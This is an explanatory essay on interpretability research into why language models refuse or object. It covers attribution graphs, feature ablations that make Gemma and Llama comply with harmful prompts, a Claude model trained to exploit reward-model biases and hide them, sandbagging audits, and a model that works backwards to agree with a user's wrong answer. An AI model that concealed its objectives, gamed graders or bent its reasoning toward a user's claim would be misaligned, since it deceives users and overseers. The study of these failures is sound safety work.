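Claude 3.5 Haiku also declines questions that it can't answer. Lindsey's team asked it for a one-word answer to "Which sport does Michael Batkin play?", using an invented name. The model apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of him. When the team removed the conversation format and gave it the start of a sentence about Batkin's sport, it wrote that he played pickleball.

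The first token of this apology is again "I", but its graph contains no chain from danger to harmful request. A group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology. These features are typically active when an assistant corrects the premise of a question or lacks the information to respond. They appear to be on by default, because features that are active in almost any conversation with an assistant feed directly into them. "Unknown name" features, which seem to be on by default whenever a name comes up, activate them further. Sports features promote naming a sport, but too weakly to outweigh the apology.

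The model can answer questions about people it has learned about because other features switch off this default. When the researchers asked the same question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features were inactive or only weakly active. Features specific to Jordan inhibited them, as did "known answer" features, which are active when the model is likely to have information about the subject of a question.

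The team tested this account by raising and lowering each group's activation on both prompts. The table shows the most likely first token after each change, with the strength of the change given as a multiple of the group's original activation.

| Question about | Change | Most likely first token |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | "I", starting an apology (99.7%) |
| Batkin | "Known answer" raised, +5× | "Chess" (51%) |
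| Batkin | "Unknown name" inhibited, −20× | "Chess" (88%) |
| Batkin | "Can't answer" inhibited, −10× | "Chess" (39%) |
| Jordan | None | "Basketball" (99.9%) |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" raised, +20× | "I", starting an apology (54%) |
| Jordan | "Known answer" inhibited, −20× | An opening bracket, then words such as "Hypothetical" (91%) |
| Jordan | "Unknown name" raised, +20× | "Basketball" (99%) |

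Most of these results fit the graph, but the last one doesn't. Raising the "unknown name" features never produced a refusal before the intervention broke the model. The changes to the features were also very large compared with their normal activity, which the team take as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism.

A refusal from ignorance should depend on whether the model has the answer, but a familiar name can be enough to switch off the default refusal. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were active, though less so than for Jordan, and when the researchers inhibited them strongly enough, the model apologised instead. For Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the people who ran the study, it apologised without any intervention,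 but raising the "known answer" features made it invent a work called "The Batson Principle". The familiarity of a name works here much like a surface cue, because it often goes together with having the answer but can decide the reply without it.

A model can refuse because it lacks information or because a request is harmful, and both refusals can begin with the same words. An objection could be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose the office assistant replies, "I can't confirm that anyone inspected the building in March." Features for a false record might have produced that reply, or it might be the default response to a question about a building the model has no information about. The default response would appear even if the inspection had taken place. A graph traced from the reply's first word could show which cause was at work, as long as the CLT has features for both.

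The model apologized when asked about Batkin partly because no feature for a familiar person switched off its default refusal. This is hard to see in a single graph, which includes only active features. The missing inhibition became visible only when the researchers compared the graph for Batkin with the one for Jordan.

### Removing features until a model complies

Work on open models has instead looked for features whose removal makes the model comply. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) did this for the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. It used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), dictionaries that reconstruct a model's activations at one point instead of predicting an MLP's output from its input. SAEs provide features but not the connections between them, so the evidence comes only from interventions.

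Their search starts from the refusal direction, a direction in the activations that, according to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. For each layer, they collected the SAE features whose decoder vectors lay closest to this direction. They tested these candidates in random blocks of five and kept a block only if removing it substantially changed the probability that the reply would begin with "I", the proxy for refusal that Lindsey's team also used. To guard against chance, they repeated this with three random seeds and kept only the features that turned up every time.

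Across 861 harmful prompts, this selection left 110 distinct features for Llama and 2,538 for Gemma. Setting them to zero made Llama comply with 70% of the prompts and Gemma with 33%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features had no such effect on Llama and affected only five prompts on Gemma, so the selected features influence refusal.

Many of the features that seemed necessary for refusal, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma, were inactive on the prompts for which they seemed necessary. When the researchers left these features out of the intervention, the number of prompts on which Llama complied fell from about 600 to 372, and for Gemma it fell from about 280 to 103, even though removing an inactive feature should make no difference. The researchers attribute this to the inactive features being backups, which switch on when an intervention removes the features that normally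 cause refusal. In Llama, 74% of the backups became active on special tokens once the usual features were removed, nearly all of them on the marker that opens the text.

Backups make it harder to test what caused an objection. Even if a researcher suppresses the features for the missing inspection and the assistant still objects, those features may have caused the objection on the original prompt, with backups taking over only after the intervention. An attribution graph of the original prompt would not show the backups.

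The features' labels were not much help either. Some features relate to harm and violence, but in both models most have labels about programming or punctuation. Prakash and colleagues suggest that this reflects the texts used to generate the labels, or that the features encode general grammatical structure. They also asked three people to match a sample of Llama's features to categories of harm, using the labels and the passages where each feature was most active. The majority judgement agreed with the categories on which the features were actually active only 13% of the time. A researcher who kept only features with sensible labels would probably discard many of those that affect the reply.

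In a separate test, the team raised the backup features on the first token of harmless requests. With a moderate increase, Gemma's replies described harms, such as "Meditation is a serious and potentially harmful practice". With a larger increase, Gemma described meditation as illegal and refused to answer. The requests themselves had not changed, so an objection with a stated reason can come entirely from features that a researcher has switched on, and the reason can be made up.

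### Shared and specific refusal features

Joad and colleagues asked whether different kinds of refusal have different causes inside the model. Their 11 kinds of prompts, taken from four benchmarks, included hate speech, help with crimes, requests for unqualified professional advice, questions too vague to answer, requests that treat the model as a person, and harmless questions from *XSTest* that sound alarming. They tested three instruction-tuned models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma-2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B). For each kind, they averaged the activations just before the reply over 32 prompts that a model should decline and over 32 harmless prompts, then used the difference between the two averages as that kind's refusal direction.

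In Gemma, the directions for different kinds of refusal typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions computed from different samples of the same kind had similarities above 0.95, so sampling noise does not explain the lower similarity between kinds. The directions fell into two clusters, with safety and content-policy refusals in one and refusals of impossible or unclear requests in the other. This division resembles the one between Lindsey's "harmful request" and "can't answer" features, even though the methods and models differ.

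Adding any of the 11 directions to the activations had almost the same effect on how often the model refused. On Gemma, each one at the highest strength raised the refusal rate to roughly 90% or more on both harmful and harmless prompts. The results were similar on Llama and Qwen, although the direction for incomplete requests worked less well on both.

The choice of direction changed the reason the model gave for refusing. Joad's team applied each direction to harmful prompts that the models already refused and used a language model to classify the replies. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, Gemma cited its own limitations in every refusal. With the direction for unqualified advice, it cited safety or ethics every time. The effect was weaker in Llama. With the person-related direction, the largest group of its replies, only 48%, cited safety or ethics.

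In one example, the team asked the model how to steal money from an old lady. When steered along the direction for unsupported requests, the model refused because it had no body and could not interact with the physical world. When steered along another direction, it still refused, but called the theft morally reprehensible. This illustrates, under more controlled conditions, the worry that a model's stated reason may have little to do with the cause of its objection, although steering may put the model in a state that no ordinary prompt produces.

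Removing a direction built from a mixture of all 11 kinds turned 70% to 87% of refusals into compliance, depending on the model. Removing a direction built from a single kind turned far fewer refusals into compliance on the same prompts, and no more than about 14% for Gemma. This suggests that many refusals share a component that no single category captures well.

To look for that component, the researchers ranked SAE features by how much more often they activated on refused harmful prompts than on harmless prompts that the model answered. They kept the top 1,000 for each kind. In each of three layers of Gemma, between 878 and 893 features appeared in all 11 lists. The rest appeared in only some lists, and several matched a particular style or subject, such as legal disclaimers or brief replies saying that the model does not understand.

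This shared core is probably smaller than it appears. The team compared ten of the 11 kinds with the same pool of harmless prompts, so a feature that is rarely active on those prompts will tend to rank highly in all ten lists. A list of 1,000 features is also long compared with the 10 that the team needed to steer the model.

The researchers also made a comparison in Gemma that is more relevant to surface cues. They computed the direction that separates harmless prompts the model wrongly refused from harmless prompts it answered. This direction was nearly perpendicular to the main harmful-versus-harmless direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. If the model treated a can of coke exactly as it treats an illegal drug, the two directions should be much closer. But the main direction also reflects differences in subject matter between harmful and harmless prompts, and the direction for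 wrong refusals was less stable. The result suggests that unnecessary refusals have a different internal pattern, but it doesn't identify that pattern.

The labels in this work have the same weakness as Prakash's. A language model labeled one SAE feature "Commissioned public-harm communications" when given examples from all the benchmarks together, and "Unsupported modality request" when given only requests beyond the model's abilities. Joad's group also recorded features only at the last token before the reply. They note that this captures the model's commitment to a reply and can miss earlier features driven by the request. So their results are better evidence of how the model forms a refusal than of what triggered it.

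### A danger that no single word supplies

The bleach and ammonia trace does reach back to the request, and it shows the model recognizing that two harmless things are dangerous in combination. The words "bleach" and "ammonia" are not alarming in the way that slurs or violent terms are, and replacing either with "lemon juice" would change the facts as well as the wording. The advertisement is objectionable because of a relation between the two products, which the model has to supply itself.

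A feature's threshold is one reason a combination like this could matter. If a danger feature gets enough input to become active only when "bleach" and "ammonia" appear together, the model would refuse to advertise the pair but would write an ordinary advertisement for either product alone.

The combination also has to form before it can have any effect. In another case that Lindsey and colleagues traced, a user disguised the subject of a harmful request, and the model refused only after it had named that subject in its reply.

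This evidence is stronger than what we have for most refusals, because changing the prompt to a single product changes the reply, the graph contains features for the danger, and inhibiting them makes the model write the advertisement. But it doesn't show how much the model represents about the situation. Warnings against mixing bleach and ammonia are common, so the model could have learned the pair of words as a cue, without representing that someone might follow the advertisement and breathe the gas. The danger features also respond to vinegar and other products, which is some evidence that the cue isn't a fixed pair of words. The inhibitions can't settle the question, because they would give the same results either way. A request to advertise a shop that sells both products in separate aisles would be more informative, because it keeps the words and removes the danger.

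The inspection record has a similar structure. Dating a form last March is fine, and so is reporting that nobody visited the building that month, but the two together make a false record. An objection based on substance should therefore depend on features that activate only when both are present.

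## Can a trace reveal a motive that the model does not state?

The objection to the inspection record might also have a cause that isn't in the request. If the graders in training tended to prefer cautious replies, the assistant might object mainly because objections used to score well, even though it mentions tenants and the fire service in its reply. If training had also taught it never to mention its grading, asking about its reasons would not reveal this cause.

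A motive here is a persistent internal state that pushes a model's replies in one direction across many different prompts. Claims about motives are hard to check in an ordinary model because nobody knows what its motives are. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by giving a model a motive they had chosen.

### A model trained to exploit its grader

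The planted motive concerns reward models. Developers commonly fine-tune assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge sample replies, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the assistant is trained to write replies that the reward model scores highly. A reward model only approximates what people want. If it consistently overrates something, such as flattery, the assistant can learn to supply it even when nobody wants it.

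Marks's team built a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that exploits such errors in general. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the team invented a study in which Oxford researchers had uncovered a set of odd biases in reward models, and used fictional documents about the study and its consequences. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* puts the number of biases at 52. In this fiction, reward models gave higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish, and to poems followed by a rhyme about the poem. They also favoured replies that encourage people to vote when the conversation is about politics, or to call 911 when it is about law.

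The researchers first fine-tuned the model to predict the text of these documents, as in pretraining, so that it learned facts about the biases. They then used example replies and reinforcement learning to train it to act on some of the biases, leaving others, including the extra rhyme and the 911 advice, out of this stage. They also penalised it for mentioning the biases, which taught it not to disclose them when asked.

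The biases left out of training show that the model learned something more general than the individual biases it was trained on. It added the extra rhyme more and more often during training, although nobody had trained it to write one. It also acted on biases that it first encountered in a prompt. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared how often the model followed a preference when the prompt attributed it to a reward model and when the prompt attributed it to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. The gap widened by 11 percentage points over training.

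Sheshadri's group repeated the procedure on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and their transcripts include an example of concealment. A user asked why the model had given a figure both as a percentage and as odds. Before the concealment training, the model attributed this to biases in reward models and cited the Oxford study. Afterwards it omitted that cause and gave a sensible reason instead, calling the odds "simply a way of expressing probabilities that I find helpful".

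### Four teams look for the motive

Marks's group then asked four teams that didn't know the objective to investigate the model. According to VentureBeat, three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and did not find it despite extensive efforts.

The model had learned to conceal its motive when writing as the assistant, but not when writing the user's side of the conversation. Marks told VentureBeat that the simulated user would sometimes reveal the motive. Sheshadri and colleagues report that this happened in 1.2% of samples in the original study, and that having the model continue a third-person text about the assistant revealed the motive in 11.4%. Neither technique worked on the Llama version after it was trained to conceal its motive. The auditors of the original model also used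 sparse autoencoders to find features that seemed related to the objective, even on innocuous questions.

The three successful teams could also read the training data, so it is unclear how much looking inside the model contributed. The sparse autoencoders had learned their features from text that included the fictional documents, which gave them ample opportunity to learn a feature for the biases. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes a repeat of the audit with AI agents in place of the human teams. A single agent found the hidden goal 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to success. The researchers had developed their agents on this same audit, so the rates may not hold for other models.

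### A feature that is always on

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace how the motive influences the reply. They trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 10 million features on the model, using only pretraining-style text, which included the fictional documents but no conversations with an assistant.

In ordinary text, one feature was active almost only where a passage mentioned the Oxford study or the biases. The researchers also tested it on 100 short questions and statements, each laid out as a human's message followed by the assistant's turn. The feature was active on all 100, whatever the subject. Without the dialogue format, it was active on only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, which touches on one of the biases. Five related features had a similar but less regular pattern, each active on between 19% and 100% of the dialogues and on at most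 3% of the plain versions.

Lindsey's team concluded that fine-tuning had tied the concept of reward-model biases to the assistant character. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) was not trained on dialogues, so the feature for this concept can't simply be one it learned for dialogue formatting. But a CLT can behave unpredictably on text unlike its training data. To find out whether the model uses the concept, the team traced three replies and intervened on them.

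In one example, a user asks for a one-line poem, and the model writes it and then adds a rhyme about the task. The graph starts from "And", the first word of the addition. The bias features receive most of their input from features for the dialogue format and for AI. Together with features for poetry, they activate features for adding a closing note to a finished text, which promote "And". When the researchers inhibited the bias features at −10 times their original activations, the probability of an extra rhyme after this poem fell from about 48% to 12%. The most likely next token became the label that opens the user's next turn, so the model would usually have stopped after the poem, as a normal assistant does.

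In another example, a user asks for the top law schools. The model lists five and then reminds the user to call 911 if they ever witness a crime. Lindsey's team sampled 50 continuations from the end of the list, and 42% mentioned 911 while 56% encouraged the user to vote. In the graph, bias features and law features jointly activate features for phrases such as "remember" and "by the way", for reporting to the authorities and for encouraging people to vote. Inhibiting the bias features reduced the two rates to 6% and 0%.

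The two replies show how a motive that is active in every dialogue can produce different behaviour in each, though neither reply is an objection. The model mentions 911 after law schools and adds a rhyme after a poem because the bias features act together with features for law and poetry, which come from the prompt and the reply so far.

### A habit that looks like the motive

The third reply has a different structure. The user asks for the best ingredient to put in a soup, in one word, and the model's most likely answer is "Chocolate" (49%). In the graph, the bias features promote "Chocolate" only weakly, even though the answer looks like the clearest expression of the motive. Features that normally have nothing to do with chocolate, such as those for herbs and aromatics, contribute more. Training had directly rewarded the model for putting chocolate in recipes, and Lindsey and colleagues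 suggest that this linked the answer directly to recipe contexts in general, alongside the route through the motive.

Even so, inhibiting the bias features at −3 times their original activations made "Vegetables" the most likely answer, at 38%. A weak influence can change the top answer when the alternatives have similar probabilities. But as with the bleach and ammonia inhibitions, this doesn't show that the model would have chosen vegetables if it had never had the motive.

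Rewarding the office assistant many times for objecting to falsified records might have a similar effect. Training could link whatever the examples have in common, such as words for forms and dates, directly to the opening of an objection. The assistant would then object to the backdated inspection record, but also to a form that is just late. Its graph might still contain a feature for honesty with a positive arrow to the output, even if most of the input came from features for paperwork. The evidence for this is a single answer about soup, but the possibility is a reason to compare the size of each route before concluding that a value caused an objection.

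### Working backwards from the user's answer

Lindsey and colleagues also found an unstated cause in the ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which nobody had planted a motive. They asked the model for floor(5 cos(23423)), which is five times the cosine of 23423, rounded down to a whole number, and told it that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate this cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, that five times 0.8 was about 4, and that the hand calculation was therefore correct. The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3.

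The researchers traced the "8" in "0.8". Features for the 4 in the user's message and for the 5 that the model was about to multiply by led to features for dividing by 5, then to features for 4/5 = 0.8, and finally to features that promote "8". The model had worked backward from the user's answer to an intermediate value that would lead to it. The "8" normally had a probability of 67%, but when the researchers inhibited any one of the five groups of features in this circuit, at −5 times their original activations, a different digit became the most likely.

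They compared this with a problem that the model could solve, floor(5 × √0.64), where the user again claimed to have got 4, this time correctly. The model's written steps contained the same 0.8, but in this graph the "8" came from features for 64 and for taking square roots. They also asked the cosine question without suggesting an answer. The model again wrote an 8 at this step, giving −0.8939, and claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph suggested that this 8 was a guess, although Lindsey's team note that an incomplete graph can't rule out a calculation they were unable to see.

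If these graphs are right, changing the user's claim should change the steps for the cosine but not for the square root. The researchers tried claims of 1, 2 and 3. The model gave the cosine as 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 respectively, agreeing with the user each time. It kept the square root at 0.8 and its final answer at 4, though for two of the claims it first wrote that its original calculation had been incorrect.

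This result is closer to an objection than the replies about poems and soup are, because it involves steps offered in support of a conclusion, and an objection also gives reasons for its verdict. If the system prompt tells the office assistant to push back, that instruction may settle the verdict, and the assistant may then find facts to support it, much as the model found a cosine to support the answer of 4. Checking for errors exposes the problem with the cosine, but it wouldn't expose the assistant's if the facts were true.

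The graph shows that the model used the user's answer but not why the model attended to it, since the method takes attention patterns as given. So the graph doesn't reveal a motive in the sense of a general aim of pleasing the user. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, might be involved, but their graphs don't show any such features.

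### Standing dispositions and the facts of the case

The always-on feature in the hidden-objective model looks sinister because the researchers knew what it represented and who had put it there. Suppose that a graph of the assistant's objection contains a feature labeled "records should be accurate", which is active in every dialogue and gets its input from the dialogue format. The feature could be a settled value that the model learned in fine-tuning, as the developer intended. It could also be something the developer never wanted, such as a learned association between accuracy and high scores from graders. The graph might show the same connections in both cases, because it doesn't record how training produced them.

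The passages that activate the feature outside dialogues could provide more evidence if they are mostly about graders or mostly about accurate records. The developer could also examine the training data, or test the model on prompts where accuracy conflicts with the graders' preferences. Lindsey and colleagues propose auditing a model's most ingrained characteristics by examining the features tied to the dialogue format. This would find settled values as well as planted motives, and someone would still have to tell them apart.

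A hidden motive may also be visible in features that respond to the situation. In the Llama replication, Sheshadri and colleagues found a sparse-autoencoder feature that activated on the tokens where the model exploited a bias, for example when it used needless decimal places, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. The same feature was active on the fictional documents. The team found it by ranking activations on the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn, so it was probably active there too, which makes the contrast with Claude 3.5 Haiku less sharp than it looks. In the original Llama model, the feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry. The evidence shows when the feature is active but does not establish that it causes the behaviour.

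An objection needs both a standing disposition and something in the situation that triggers it. A disposition that is active in every dialogue can't explain why the assistant objects to one request and accepts another. The facts of the situation aren't enough either, since a model with no disposition toward accurate records could represent the missing inspection and still fill in the form.

| Case | Input from disposition | Input from situation | Total | Objection feature |
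|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection, backdated record | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 | Active |
| Real inspection, late paperwork | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | Inactive |
| No inspection, disposition absent | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Inactive |

In the graph for the backdated record, the disposition supplies more than half of the input, but that doesn't by itself make it the main cause of the objection. The disposition contributes just as much when the paperwork is merely late, and the assistant doesn't object then. The difference between the two requests is the situation.

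A researcher tracing an objection should therefore look for both situational inputs and features that are active in every dialogue, and test each by inhibiting it. If the situational input comes from the word "illegal", a surface cue may have triggered a real disposition towards accuracy. If the graph contains only features that are active in every dialogue, the assistant may be objecting out of a general tendency to object, mostly regardless of the facts of the inspection.

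### Looking for a motive already in mind

Lindsey and colleagues had a good idea of what they would find in both studies. They acknowledge that they had "a clear guess" about the arithmetic prompts, and they knew the other model's objective from the work of Marks and colleagues. Their results show that a graph can confirm a suspected motive and add detail to it, but they don't show whether a graph can find a motive that nobody suspected.

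In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team of researchers tried to work out which of ten models were deliberately underperforming on tests. Several techniques, including sparse autoencoders, showed promise only when the researchers applied them after the game had ended and they knew the answer. The researchers caution that this success is not strong evidence that the techniques would have worked during the game.

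In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools on many more models. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and to deny having it. An AI agent then tried to identify each behaviour. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the most useful tool, in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the target model to continue. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

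Results also depended on whether the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it or from example conversations. On one set of models trained on documents, tools that read or alter activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models trained on conversations the rate stayed at about 34%. Marks's model also began with documents, so it may have been easier to audit than a model that picks up a motive from ordinary training. The comparison did not include attribution graphs, and it tested only AI agents using the tools. The agents sometimes made little use of a tool or couldn't tell its signal from noise, so a skilled person might do better.

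When a model gives a reason for its objection, an investigator can start with that reason as a hypothesis. An unstated motive provides no such starting point, and in a released model nobody knows beforehand whether one exists. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would quite likely miss important safety-relevant computation, and that finding no problem should change anyone's view of a model only modestly. So if a graph of the inspection objection contained no features for graders or rewards, that would be weak evidence that the assistant wasn't writing for a grader.

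## Can a long, reasoned objection be traced, or only its first word?

An attribution graph explains the choice of one token, but the office assistant's objection might be a hundred words long. Suppose it begins, "I'd rather not date this record last March. Nobody inspected the building that month, and the tenants and the fire service will rely on the record." To trace this reply, a researcher first has to decide which token to start with.

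We may learn very little from the first word. Researchers could use "I" as a proxy for the whole decision in Claude 3.5 Haiku only because its refusals had a standard opening. A model with more varied openings could just as easily begin with "I'd be happy to", so a graph of its "I" would consist mostly of features for starting a reply. In this example the assistant commits to objecting at "rather", so a researcher could trace the difference between the logits of "rather" and "be" at that position.

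Tracing a later word doesn't show why the model began to object, because by then the input includes the model's own earlier words, such as "rather not". For example, the missing inspection could be prominent in a graph of "tenants" without having influenced "rather".

Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply. If that reasoning contains the sentence "I should decline this", a graph of the reply will probably lead back to that sentence, so the researcher has to look earlier for the decision.

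Tracing every word of a long objection is hardly practical. A hundred-word objection has about 130 tokens, and each would need its own graph. Haiku's largest CLT averages 235 active features per token, so the reply alone would have more than 30,000. Researchers can merge graphs, as some have done for replies to suicidal disclosures, or let each node represent more than one token.

### Moral verdicts of one word

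There seems to be no published attribution graph of a reasoned objection, though one described in other terms would be easy to miss. The closest work uses other methods to study moral judgement. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) looked for the components that lead 14 open models to complete a phrase such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified" or "wrong". They copied the output of one attention head (one of the parallel units that make up attention) from one prompt into a slightly different prompt and measured how much the answer changed.

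A head that moves the answer might respond to the moral content, to any judgement of someone's conduct, or just to the word "morally". To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs differ in a moral standard, some in another standard (prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence), and some only in how good a thing or situation is. Five annotators who did not know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 passed. The researchers gave the models each pair with and without the word "morally".

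In each model, the ten heads that had seemed to be moral mattered about as much for other norms. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on pairs about other norms, was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it. So the models use largely the same heads to judge a theft as to judge a rude remark or a risky shortcut. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral questions, removing these heads took away 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads.

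The SAE features that had seemed to separate moral from neutral prompts responded mostly to the word "morally" or "ethically" at the end of the prompt. The models still represented which standard applied. When the prompt ended in "is a matter of", they ranked the annotators' choice as the most probable of the five standards 81% to 92% of the time. But this information had only a small effect on the verdict. In seven of the eight models tested, removing or swapping the direction for moral words weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2% to 11%.

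A graph of the inspection objection could therefore contain a feature labelled "morally wrong" that really just detects a word, as well as components that would be just as active if the assistant were criticising the form's layout. Liga and colleagues tested one-word verdicts on short phrases and gave the instruction-tuned models plain text without the conversation format. Their results don't cover how a model turns a verdict into a reply with reasons.

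### One set of features for a whole turn

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, published in June 2026, replaces the token with the turn, meaning one message from the user or one reply from the assistant. The researchers averaged the residual stream over all *n* tokens of a turn,

*h*(average) = (1/*n*) Σ *h*ᵢ, summed over the tokens *i* of the turn

and trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct these averages. They used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and a large public collection of conversations with chatbots. The dictionary has 32,768 features, of which about 128 are active for a turn of any length.

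Much of the activation vector at a single token concerns that token and the one likely to follow. These details change from word to word and largely cancel out when the vectors are averaged over a turn, while a topic, tone or kind of request persists. For example, one reply in the data claimed that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95 (it is 88). The turn-averaged features active for this reply included one for confidently stating incorrect facts. An ordinary SAE, trained on single tokens, produced features for digits and numerical reasoning but none for the error. The researchers picked such examples by hand to illustrate the contrast.

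In a graph built from these features, each node is one feature in one turn at one of four layers. For a conversation of ten turns and 250 tokens, this reduces the number of possible nodes from about 128,000 to about 5,000. The weight of an arrow from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is

*A*ₛₜ = (1/*n*) Σ *f*ₛ (*d*ₛ · *g*ᵢ), summed over the *n* tokens *i* of the source's turn

where *f*ₛ is the source's activation, *d*ₛ is its direction, and *g*ᵢ measures how the target's average input would respond to a small change in the model's activations at token *i*. The weight is an approximation that works best for small changes.

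The researchers first used these graphs to find out which part of a system prompt influenced a reply. They wrote a prompt of 12 paragraphs, each with its own instruction, and eight questions that each called for one paragraph. For each question, they compared that paragraph's share of the system prompt's total attribution with its share for a neutral question. The share rose in all eight cases, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. When a user wrote about feeling hopeless, the share of the paragraph about a crisis line rose from 6.2% to 7.2%.

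The building management company's instruction to push back on doubtful requests could be one such paragraph. Its share in a graph of the objection would mean little without a baseline, because a paragraph can have a large share for any question. In the experiment, the paragraph about the assistant's identity had a share of about 20% even when the question was neutral. A rise of one point above the baseline would be evidence that the instruction contributed to the objection, but it wouldn't show that the assistant would not have objected without it.

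### A conversation that slid from refusal to compliance

The second case is a real 14-turn conversation in which the model refused, then complied, and finally lapsed into repetitive text. The researchers traced the repetitive text, so their graph doesn't directly explain the refusal or the compliance. Automatic pruning cut the graph from 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million arrows to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 arrows. The researchers then selected a chain of features by hand from the pruned graph.

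The chain starts in earlier turns with features for safety disclaimers, nuclear weapons design and domination. These feed into a feature for prompts that try to override an AI's safety rules, which feeds into a feature for repetitive or looping text. On this account, the model's output broke down after a long attempt to get around its safety training.

The researchers then built a similar graph for the same conversation from ordinary features, which were trained on single tokens and added up over each turn. None of these features represented attempts to override safety rules. The arrows into the repetitive text led back to features such as "chemical compound names" and "JSON", a data format. A reader of this graph might conclude that stray words had caused the breakdown.

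The turn-averaged graph is easier to make sense of, but it could still be wrong, and turn-averaged dictionaries did worse than the others on general tests. On 300 conversations of two, four or six turns, the researchers nudged the source features of the strongest arrows and measured the change in the targets. The arrows' weights agreed substantially with the measured effects for all types of dictionary, but least for the turn-averaged one. Agreement also fell as conversations grew longer, and the case study's conversation had 14 turns, more than twice as many as the longest one tested. Turn-averaged graphs had the lowest completeness and replacement scores too. The choice between the two accounts of the case study therefore rests mainly on which one makes more sense to a person.

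### How the unit of analysis can decide the answer

The same choice could determine what seems to have caused the inspection objection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the employee's message has 60 tokens. The word "illegal" produces a signal of strength 6 at its own position and nothing elsewhere, while a signal for "request to falsify a document" has strength 1 at 40 positions. Averaged over the message, the signal for "illegal" is 0.1 and the signal for falsification is about 0.67. A dictionary that keeps only the 128 or so strongest features might drop "illegal", unless attention has copied its signal to many later tokens. In the graph, the objection would then seem to rest on the request to falsify a document, even if the word "illegal" had made the difference.

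Features trained on single tokens have the opposite bias, and could make an objection that rested on the facts look like a reaction to a word. No single token expresses the fact that nobody inspected the building, so a graph may show it as separate features for "nobody", "March" and "form", while "illegal" has a clear node of its own.

Two tests measured this trade-off. In the first, a language model read a list of a turn's features and tried to pick the right turn out of ten. It succeeded 95.0% of the time when the list ranked single-token features by their peak activation, and 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged features. In the second, a language model compared two lists and chose the one that described the turn's general characteristics more completely. It chose the turn-averaged list 87.9% of the time on average. Single-token features therefore preserve details of wording better than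 turn-averaged features, but they capture the nature of the request less well.

They also trained a nested dictionary, in which half of the features learn to reconstruct the average over a turn and all of them together reconstruct each token. It had the highest completeness and replacement scores. A graph built from it could in principle contain nodes for both "illegal" and the request to falsify a document, so a researcher could compare their arrows. However, the nested dictionary missed some of the broader features that the turn-averaged one found, perhaps because it had only half as many features for reconstructing the average.

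### Grouping and labelling features automatically

A researcher's choice of groups and labels can prejudge the cause of an objection, as can the unit of analysis. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the grouping and labeling. Its graphs use neurons. For each neuron, it calculates an attribution profile, which lists how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each of the most likely next tokens.

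Features are usually labelled from the passages where they are most active, which directs attention to the words right around the activation. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Arora and colleagues found that the preceding eight tokens account well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. Neurons in later layers increasingly draw on text further back. A feature active on the full stop at the end of the employee's message might therefore get a label about punctuation, even if its input came from the mention of the missing inspection several sentences earlier.

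To group neurons, ADAG compares their profiles. If *a* is the similarity of two neurons' inputs and *b* the similarity of their effects on the output, with negative values set to zero, their overall similarity is the harmonic mean

*s* = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.9, the harmonic mean is 0.18, whereas the ordinary average is 0.5, so two neurons count as similar only if they respond to the same words and push the output the same way. ADAG averages these scores over all the prompts in which both neurons appear, and a clustering algorithm then sorts the neurons into as many groups as the researchers choose. In the inspection example, features for the false record and for "illegal" both push towards an objection, but they respond to different words, so this method would tend to put them in different groups.

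ADAG also scores its labels. One language model writes several candidate descriptions of the words that activate a group. Another model, given only a description and the prompts, predicts how much each token contributes. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual contributions, and ADAG keeps the description with the highest score. It describes and scores each group's effects on the next token in a similar way.

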